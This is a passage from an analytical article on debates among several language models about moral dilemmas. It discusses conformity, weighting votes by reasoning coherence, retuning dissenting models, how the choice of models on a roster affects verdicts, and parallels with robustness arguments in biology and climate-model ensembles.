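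Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the values behind the verdicts. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They measured the overlap between two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.42 when GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached agreement after first disagreeing, but only from 0.23 to 0.27 when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty after changing their verdicts.

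This could happen without persuasion, because an agent that switches for any reason must then justify its new verdict, and will probably cite the values that usually support it. A designer can compare these explanations with ones the same model wrote when it reached that verdict unaided. If the values GPT-4.1 favours are equally common in both, the overlap is not evidence that its arguments persuaded the other model. In another test, the researchers told the models to emphasise empathy. GPT-4.1 then mentioned it in 49% of its messages to Claude, up from 26%, but the number of rounds and revisions hardly changed.

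A more direct test is to vary what an agent reads before it answers again.

| The agent reads | What a change of verdict would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only its own previous answer | Second thoughts or random variation |
| The other agent's verdict without reasons | Conformity |
| The other agent's reasons without its verdict or name | A response to the argument |
| A deliberately poor argument for the same verdict | Conformity, or weakness at judging arguments |

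If a model changes its verdict in 30% of cases after reading a verdict alone and in 32% after reading the full argument, the argument adds very little. If the figures are 5% and 32%, the model is probably responding to the reasons, although they may be persuasive without being sound. The designer can then put a factual error in the argument and see whether the model notices it.

### Weighting votes by the quality of the reasoning

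Designers can also make influence unequal on purpose, by giving more weight to agents that reason well. Sela weighted the evaluators in the policy panels using Claude Sonnet 4's scores for how faithfully each one reasoned from its assigned value. Claude received only the evaluator's explanation and the value's name and definition, without the rankings, the list of options or the debate.

An evaluator's first choice earns two points, its second choice one and its third none. Sela multiplied these points by the evaluator's coherence score, which runs from 0 to 1. With a score of 0.6, for example, the first choice earns 1.2 points and the second 0.6.

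This strengthens the majority only if its members have higher scores, on average, than the dissenters. Suppose that four of seven evaluators prefer one option. If those four have scores of 0.6 and the three dissenters have scores of 0.9, the majority's share of the weighted first choices is 2.4/5.1 = 47%, down from 57% unweighted. If the scores are reversed, its share rises to 3.6/5.4 = 67%.

In the child welfare panels, weighting lowered average concentration from 46.1% to 40.8%. The pragmatism and simplicity evaluators had low scores (0.59 and 0.61) and usually voted for the leading option, so weighting gave dissenters more influence. On housing, concentration rose from 22.9% to 26.6%. Sela attributes this to the high scores of the performance and risk-tolerance evaluators, which tended to favour looser zoning. The table shows the average housing scores as shares of the seven seats.

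| Evaluator's value | Average coherence | Most common choice | Weight in seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.95 | Looser zoning | 1.28 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.86 | Looser zoning | 1.16 |
| Security (three evaluators) | 0.72 | Rent control | 0.97 each |
| Pragmatism | 0.63 | Public housing | 0.85 |
| Simplicity | 0.61 | Rent control | 0.82 |

These averages only partly support Sela's explanation. If every evaluator made its most common choice, rent control would lead with four votes, and weighting would reduce its share from 57% to 53%. Giving looser zoning more weight increases concentration only in runs where that option is close to the lead. Sela does not give the formula for weighted concentration, so readers can't check the calculation directly.

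Unequal weights can also raise concentration by chance. In a vote of three to three to one, each leading option has 43% of the votes. Once the weights differ, one of the two usually moves ahead. If the performance, risk-tolerance and simplicity evaluators backed one option and the security evaluators another, the first would have 46%. Shuffling the weights at random among the evaluators can raise the leader's average share of first choices but can't lower it. The fall in concentration on child welfare is therefore better evidence that coherence mattered than the rise on housing, which random weights might also have produced. Recalculating the result a thousand times with shuffled scores would test this.

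The scores were fairly stable. When GPT-5.2 scored a sample of the same explanations, its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.74 on child welfare and 0.88 on housing. But coherence measures how faithful an explanation is to its assigned value, not whether it is morally sound. Sela acknowledges that an explanation may also score well because an option naturally suits the value's vocabulary, as "stability" suits security. Claude Sonnet 4 was not on the panel, but its scores affected how much every vote counted. According to a note on the housing results, weighting the votes changed the winner in 19 of 35 runs.

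Sela recommends reporting the weighted and unweighted results together. If they differ, the designer should also name the evaluators whose weights caused the difference, so that readers can look at their explanations.

### Retuning models that disagree

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered a dissenting model instead of reducing its weight. Models rated summaries of 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 to 1 for moral acceptability under five approaches: justice, virtue, deontology (judging by duties and rules), utilitarianism (judging by effects on welfare) and common sense. The models did not discuss their ratings.

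The method assumes that each case is either acceptable or unacceptable under a given theory, and that each model has a typical rating for both kinds. It alternates between two steps until the results settle:

1. Estimate the probability that each case is acceptable from all the models' ratings.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each model's typical ratings and how widely they vary.

If $a_m$ is the rating from model *m*, and $f_{m1}$ and $f_{m0}$ describe how likely that rating is for acceptable and unacceptable cases, the pooled probability γ satisfies

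$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_m\frac{f_{m1}(a_m)}{f_{m0}(a_m)}$$

where π is the probability of "acceptable" before any ratings. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini's typical ratings were 0.66 for acceptable cases and 0.42 for unacceptable ones. Llama 2 13B's were closer together, at 0.53 and 0.40. With the published estimates of their variation, a rating of 0.3 from GPT-4o-mini favours "unacceptable" by about 30 to 1, but the same rating from Llama does so by only 2.5 to 1.

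One model can therefore outweigh several others. Suppose three models with Llama's estimates rate a case at 0.6, and GPT-4o-mini rates it at 0.3. The three together favour "acceptable" by about 12 to 1, but GPT-4o-mini's rating favours "unacceptable" by about 30 to 1. If both answers were equally likely at first, the pooled probability of "acceptable" is 12/(12 + 30) = 29%. The plain average of the four ratings is 0.53, just on the acceptable side. The formula also treats the ratings as independent, so it counts an error shared by several models more than once.

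A model counts as reliable here if its ratings fit the pattern in the models' ratings, because the calculation uses no human verdicts. Yuan and colleagues state that they aim for coherence, not correctness. To test the method, they added a fake model that rated every case 0 or 1 at random. With simple averaging, these extreme ratings dominated, and the fake model agreed with the pooled result more than any real model did. With the reliability estimates, it had little influence. The test shows that the method can discount random ratings, but not how it treats a model with a consistent minority view.

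The researchers then retuned Llama 2 13B, which agreed least with the pooled verdicts on deontology and utilitarianism. They gave it copies of the tokens for those two words and trained only the copies and a small output layer. Training moved the model's ratings towards the consensus, with a penalty for large changes to the tokens' meaning. The table shows the model's agreement with the consensus as an F1 score, where 100 is perfect.

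| Models in the consensus | Theory | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Deontology | 37.7 | 59.0 |
| Four | Utilitarianism | 41.6 | 49.8 |
| Five | Deontology | 38.8 | 44.9 |
| Five | Utilitarianism | 40.8 | 46.7 |

Yuan and colleagues take such gains as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. But the gains could also come from learning a consistent bias. If the other models always favoured the storyteller, retuning could teach Llama to do the same, and its score would rise. A useful control would be to train Llama on a deliberately biased consensus and see whether its score rises as much.

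Retuning failed when the consensus was weak. In a group made up only of Llama models, the retuned Llama 2 7B agreed slightly less with the others than before. When retuning works, it removes the differences that designers mix models to get. It makes more sense for a model that misunderstands "deontology" than for one that understands it and reaches another conclusion. The earlier test, which gives a model a moral rule and checks whether it can apply it, would help distinguish the two cases.

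### How to measure influence in a new debate

The first step is to save each agent's verdict before it sees any other agent's. These verdicts should come from the debate itself, because its instructions can change a model's judgment before any discussion. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen questioned Gemini alone, it blamed only the other party in about 27% of the dilemmas, compared with 51% to 52% in the first round of simultaneous debates. It had not read another model's answer in either case.

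For each pair of models, the designer can then count how often each model's opening verdict won when the two started with different verdicts. Debates that end without agreement, or on a verdict neither model held at first, need separate counts. The content of the winning verdicts also matters. In this invented example, models A and B settle 70 disagreements over whether to blame the writer.

| Opening verdicts | A's verdict prevails | B's verdict prevails |
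|---|---|---|
| A clears the writer, B blames them | 45 | 5 |
| A blames the writer, B clears them | 7 | 13 |

The verdict that clears the writer wins 58 of the 70 debates (83%), including most of those where B defends it. A wins 52 (74%), largely because it opens more often with that verdict, which both models accept more readily. Replacing A might therefore change the results less than expected, and retelling the same stories from the other person's side could change them a great deal.

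## Whether the choice of models is itself arbitrary

Suppose a woman reads her brother's private messages because she fears he has started gambling again. Models A and B find this permissible, and models C, D and E do not. A designer who wants a three-model debate can choose from these five models in ten ways. If the majority of opening verdicts decides the outcome, the three groups that include both A and B reach "permissible" and the other seven reach "not permissible".

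A designer who has access to A, B and C will therefore report the opposite verdict from one who has access to C, D and E, even if neither chose the models for their moral views. The verdict can also change when developers release new models. With one seat for each of the five models, the woman loses by two votes to three. If A's developer releases two more versions that judge as A does, she wins by four to three, although nobody has offered a new reason. She also wins if each country gets one seat instead, and C, D and E come from one country while A and B come from two others.

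### No neutral population of models

A pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen Americans about the messages can say whom the sample represents, because the population is defined and each member has a known chance of being chosen. A designer who picks five models has no comparable population to draw from.

Commercial decisions determine which models are on sale this month. Public platforms offer many more, but a large share are modified copies of a few originals. The set of all possible models is no better as a population to sample from, because a developer could train a model to give either verdict, and nothing determines how many of each kind to count. So if three of five models condemn the woman, a margin of error around that 60% would have no clear meaning.

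In practice, researchers choose models largely by access and price. Most of the debate designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed used GPT models, but that is little evidence of whether GPT is a good moral judge. Sela's policy panels used small models, which researchers can run cheaply. Developers also withdraw old models, so someone who repeats a debate two years later may have to use different ones.

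### Rules for allocating seats

A designer who selects models by a rule, instead of picking them one by one, still has to choose the rule. Suppose the three versions of A are on sale alongside B, C, D and E. Five companies make these models, and C's developer made it by retuning D. The market shares and population figures in the table are invented.

| Basis for seats or votes | Permissible | Not permissible | What the designer must assume |
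|---|---|---|---|
| One seat per model | 4 | 3 | Every release is a separate judge |
| One seat per developer | 2 | 3 | A company's models amount to one view |
| One seat per model family | 2 | 2 | Models with a common ancestor add little to one another |
| One seat per country | 2 | 1 | A developer's country shapes its models' moral judgment |
| Market share | 55% | 45% | Wider use gives a model more moral authority |
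| Human population represented | 25% | 75% | Each model reproduces some group's judgment, and larger groups deserve more votes |

Three of these rules clear the woman, two condemn her and one produces a tie.

Giving each model one seat is the easiest rule to apply but also the easiest to manipulate, because a company gains votes by releasing more versions. Giving each developer one seat prevents this, but it doesn't make the seats independent. In Chen's tests, models from different providers shared almost as many errors as models from the same provider. Giving each model family one seat deals with retuned copies more directly, provided that developers disclose which models they built on. If one company trained its model on another's outputs, outsiders may not know that the two are related.

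Giving each country one seat assumes that a model's values are related to where it was developed. Buyl and colleagues found differences between models from different countries, but also among American models. Under this rule, Google, xAI and Anthropic would share one vote, and the designer would have to choose which of their models casts it.

Market share partly reflects price and which assistant comes with a phone or an office program. Weighting votes by market share also works against one reason for mixing models, which is to depend less on one company's values, because if a company has more than half of the market, its model wins every vote.

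Weighting by population has a more obvious moral appeal, but the designer must first show that the models represent the people in question. Jin and colleagues' results across 107 languages give little reason to assume that they do. A designer with survey data good enough to assign the weights could use the survey directly and leave the models out. Even then, a majority of people may be wrong about whether the woman should have read the messages.

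### What changing the roster can reveal

Using the same model for every debater is also a choice of models. Of the five possible same-model debates, two would probably clear the woman and three would probably condemn her, and each might end in a unanimous verdict. So even if the choice of models is arbitrary, that is no reason to go back to a single model. Mixing models at least forces the designer to publish a list of them, which readers can question.

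Publishing the list of models doesn't justify the choice. A reader who sees that models A, B and C judged the case can't tell whether models C, D and E would have disagreed with them. The designer can find out only by running the debate with other sets of models, which requires more than one model.

Trying other rosters can also show which verdicts depend on the choice of models. Suppose the woman then posts her brother's messages online, and only A finds this permissible. In all ten three-model rosters, the majority verdict is against her, because at most one model dissents. The designer can report that the choice of three models from these five affects the verdict on reading the messages but not the verdict on posting them.

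When models vote independently, the share of rosters that support a verdict adds no information to the original count. If two of five models favour a verdict, it will have a majority in exactly three of the ten possible three-model rosters. The share becomes informative when the models in each roster debate, because some models have more influence than others. If A always kept its verdict of "permissible" and the models that disagreed always switched to it, "permissible" would win in all six rosters that contain A instead of in three.

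The share of rosters that reach a verdict is not the probability that the verdict is right, either. With three versions of A, the designer can form 35 three-model rosters, and 22 of them clear the woman. The share that clear her has risen from 30% to 63% because one company released more versions of its model.

### Agreement as evidence

Scientists had to decide how far to trust agreement among imperfect models long before language models existed. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Levins (1966) recommended studying one problem with several mathematical models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called such a result a robust theorem.

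One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. His first model allowed only distinct types of environment, while his second allowed a continuous range. Both led to the claim, but both ignored genetics, so he added a third model with a simple genetic system. A designer can likewise add a model that removes an assumption the others share. If A to E all learned mainly from English text, adding a model that learned mainly from other languages would test more than adding a sixth English one, whichever companies made the models.

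Levins also described a result that he did not trust, even though two models supported it. In both models, species that could multiply faster had smaller average populations. He traced this to a questionable feature that the models shared, in which a high growth rate also made populations crash faster when they were too large. Adding predators from outside could reverse the result in the simpler model.

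Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, questioned whether agreement among models is evidence about nature. If we know that at least one model in a set is true, anything that all of them imply must be true. But if all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, it is unclear why their agreement should count. In a simulated moral debate, usually nobody knows whether any of the models always judges correctly. If the designer knew that one did, a unanimous verdict would have to be right. Without that knowledge, adding varied models may raise the chance of including such a model, but it does not show that the set contains one.

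The philosopher Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, defended the search for agreement and also explained how it can mislead. If a result has *m* independent derivations and each fails with probability $p_0$, all of them fail with probability

$$p_p=p_0^m$$

If three derivations each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will fail together in only 0.8% of cases. Wimsatt warned that researchers often assume this independence without enough evidence, and he called the result illusory robustness.

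His main example is a dispute in evolutionary biology about group selection, the process by which traits spread because groups that have them do better than other groups. The biologist Michael Wade examined twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that group selection would rarely matter. Different biologists had built the models, some sympathetic to the idea and some sceptical, and most of the models' simplifications differed. Yet there were five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker, that kept recurring. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five.

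Wade discovered the models' shared bias after he bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower selection among individuals. Giving each of the twelve models one vote would have produced a confident but wrong answer, and leaving out any one model would hardly have changed it. Models built by biologists sympathetic to group selection did not correct the bias either, so AI models from developers with opposing values may still share an assumption that none of the developers has noticed.

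Under Wimsatt's procedure, a researcher who finds a result that several methods share should also establish the conditions under which it holds and explain the cases where it fails. For the private messages, this means finding out why A and B disagree with the others. If A and B assume that the brother would lose his house, while C, D and E assume that he has only relapsed once, stating the facts more fully may remove the disagreement. If all five accept the same facts and still disagree about privacy, the disagreement is about values, and counting seats can't settle it.

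Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that using different materials or assumptions does not guarantee the kind of independence that matters for evidence. They distinguish such differences from probabilistic independence, which concerns how the chance of one result depends on another, given whether the hypothesis is true. In the following invented case, a second model's agreement makes a verdict less credible.

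| | If the act is wrong | If the act is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| C condemns it | 70% | 40% |
| D condemns it | 70% | 40% |
| Both condemn it | 45% | 35% |

Someone who begins undecided should think the act 64% likely to be wrong after C condemns it, since 0.70/(0.70 + 0.40) = 0.64. If D also condemns it, the figure falls to 56%, since 0.45/(0.45 + 0.35) = 0.56. This happens because the two models mostly condemn the same acceptable acts by mistake, perhaps whenever a story mentions privacy, but often recognise different real wrongs, a pattern that a reader could not detect from the names of their developers.

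The philosopher Jonah Schupbach suggests looking instead at which alternative explanations new evidence can rule out. Suppose C and D condemned the woman, possibly because her brother told the story. Having another model read the same version can't rule out that explanation, but having C and D read her version might. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that this reasoning carries over from experiments to agreement among models. Schupbach's approach still helps in choosing the next test, because it requires the designer to name the suspected cause of agreement.

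### Climate models as a parallel

Climate scientists also rely on groups of models that nobody selected as a representative sample. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from research centres around the world. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) explains that these collections contain whatever models institutions had the resources and interest to contribute. Researchers call them "ensembles of opportunity". The research groups share literature, methods and even sections of code, so counting every model equally can give near-copies too much weight.

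Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, found strong similarities between models from the same institution, between successive versions of a model, and between models that shared an atmospheric component. They concluded that researchers should not assume that the models are independent. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* reports that the next generation of models matched observations better and that the poorest models had disappeared, but that most still had strong ties to their predecessors.

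The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) summarises a later study that traced the ancestry of 167 climate models from 38 centres and sorted them into 14 families. The three largest families made up about 52% of the fifth CMIP collection and about 70% of the sixth. If each family had one vote, those three would have only 21% of the votes. Climate science therefore shows the same effect as the three copies of A, and the effect grew between the two collections.

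Researchers have tried to identify related models by tracing their ancestry or by measuring how similar their outputs are. Abramowitz and colleagues describe one study in which sharing even a single component, such as the ocean model, made two climate models' results measurably closer. But ancestry can be hard to trace, since not all code is public and a new version number may mean a large revision at one modelling centre and a small one at another. Language-model developers usually disclose less than these centres do.

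Output is easier to compare. A simple rule gives each model less weight the more it resembles the rest:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{\sum_j s_{ij}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of models *i* and *j*, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and each model has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the three versions of A are identical and all other pairs of models are unrelated, each version gets a third of a vote, and the woman again loses, two votes to three.

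The result depends on how the designer measures similarity. If the versions of A have a similarity of 0.2 to one another on a large set of cases, each gets a weight of 0.71 and the woman wins 3.1 to 3. At 0.3, she loses 2.9 to 3. If the versions of A are identical but C, D and E have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, those three have 1.5 votes in total and she wins 2 to 1.5.

Models may also resemble one another because they are right. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of two climate models whose results are close together, with the observations falling between them. A rule that penalises similarity would reduce the weight of the two most accurate models. They argue that models ought to agree where good evidence exists, and that independence matters where evidence is lacking. A designer of moral debates could therefore measure similarity on disputed cases and ignore agreement on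 settled ones, such as whether robbery is wrong. But a moral dilemma has no observations that could show whether C, D and E are near-copies or three good judges.

Choosing the best performers does not avoid the problem either. Abramowitz and colleagues cite evidence that selecting climate models by performance, without considering how dependent they are on one another, can produce a worse average than selecting them at random. The same could happen with the five language models that score highest on benchmarks, since more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

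Climate researchers can at least test a weighting scheme on data they did not use to set the weights. Even so, Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) examined several arguments for treating agreement among models about future climate as significant. None showed that a hypothesis the models of the time agreed on was likely to be true, or that the agreement should make scientists much more confident in it. Her conclusion covers only those arguments and models, not other evidence for climate change.

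Corey Dethier says a similar view appears to be the consensus among philosophers, but blames the reliance on agreement, not the models, which may be more informative if researchers use them in other ways. The arguments in a moral debate may also be more useful than the vote. If B points out that the brother had asked his sister to watch for signs of a relapse, a reader can check the story and judge whether that matters, regardless of how many models agree with B.

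### A test of the roster

A designer can't avoid choosing models but can measure how much the choice matters. The test below takes the replies to the objection that this choice is arbitrary and applies them to an actual debate.

1. Before seeing any verdicts, write down which models are eligible, how seats are allocated, and how to treat ties and missing answers. An example is "the newest general-purpose model from every developer whose service we can buy on 1 October for less than a stated price".
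2. Collect independent votes from all eligible models, and count them under at least one other seat rule.
3. Leave out each model in turn, then each developer, family and country.
4. Run the debate with different rosters, and swap the models between roles and speaking positions.
5. Repeat some debates without changing anything.
6. Report how many rosters support each verdict, how many end without one, and which models the result depends on.

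Fixing the rule in advance matters because a designer can easily find a roster that gives the answer they want. In the original example, only three of the ten rosters clear the woman, but someone who tries three different rosters at random has a 71% chance of finding at least one of them. If the report mentions only that roster, readers can't know about the others.

Leaving out a single model may not reveal the influence of a model family. The table shows the votes when the debate includes all three versions of A.

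| Left out | Permissible | Not permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| One version of A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C, D or E | 4 | 2 |
| All versions of A | 1 | 3 |
| C and D, which belong to one family | 4 | 1 |
| All models from C's country | 4 | 0 |

Removing one version of A produces a tie, and removing all three reverses the verdict. An honest researcher would report that the panel cleared the woman four to three and that this result depends on the A family.

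Swapping roles takes more work. If each debate has a prosecutor, a defender and a judge, ten rosters with six ways of assigning the roles make 60 debates for one dilemma. The designer can halve this by using three arrangements per roster, in which each model takes each role once. Suppose "permissible" wins 21 of the full 60 debates, including 11 of the 12 that model A judged and 10 of the other 48. The verdict then depends more on whether A is the judge than on which models take part.

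Repeating a debate unchanged shows how often the verdict varies by chance. Sela's mixed panels on housing often reached different verdicts when rerun with the same models in the same roles. If verdicts differ no more often between two rosters than between repeat runs of one roster, changing the models has had no visible effect.

There is no natural threshold for calling a verdict independent of the roster. A designer might call a verdict stable if it stays the same when any one developer's models are removed and wins at least 90% of the debates, but another designer could reasonably set a stricter threshold for a medical policy than for a quarrel about a holiday. The threshold belongs in the written rule, because a designer who sets it after the debates can make almost any verdict pass or fail.

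### Why all the rosters can agree and still be wrong

Suppose all five models condemn the woman. Every roster then starts with the same verdict, every seat rule in the earlier table gives the same result, and removing a country changes nothing. These checks only rearrange the five models' judgments, so if all five give too much weight to privacy, every roster the designer can form from them does too.

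A shared bias is a plausible worry in a case about private messages, since Russo and colleagues found that models cite autonomy far more often than people do. Changing the roster can't show whether models share this bias, because every model tried may have it.

Better evidence has to come from outside the roster, as it did when Wade bred his beetles. Nobody can test by experiment whether reading the messages was wrong, but a designer who suspects the models of overvaluing privacy can retune a copy of one to give privacy less weight. If the copy still condemns the woman, and gives her promise not to look as the reason, the verdict probably doesn't depend on privacy alone. The designer can also ask people with opposing views on privacy which facts the models ignored. Both checks require someone to suspect a particular bias first. The biologists who built the group-selection models didn't suspect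 theirs, and a bias that developers, designers and readers all share could go unnoticed in the same way.
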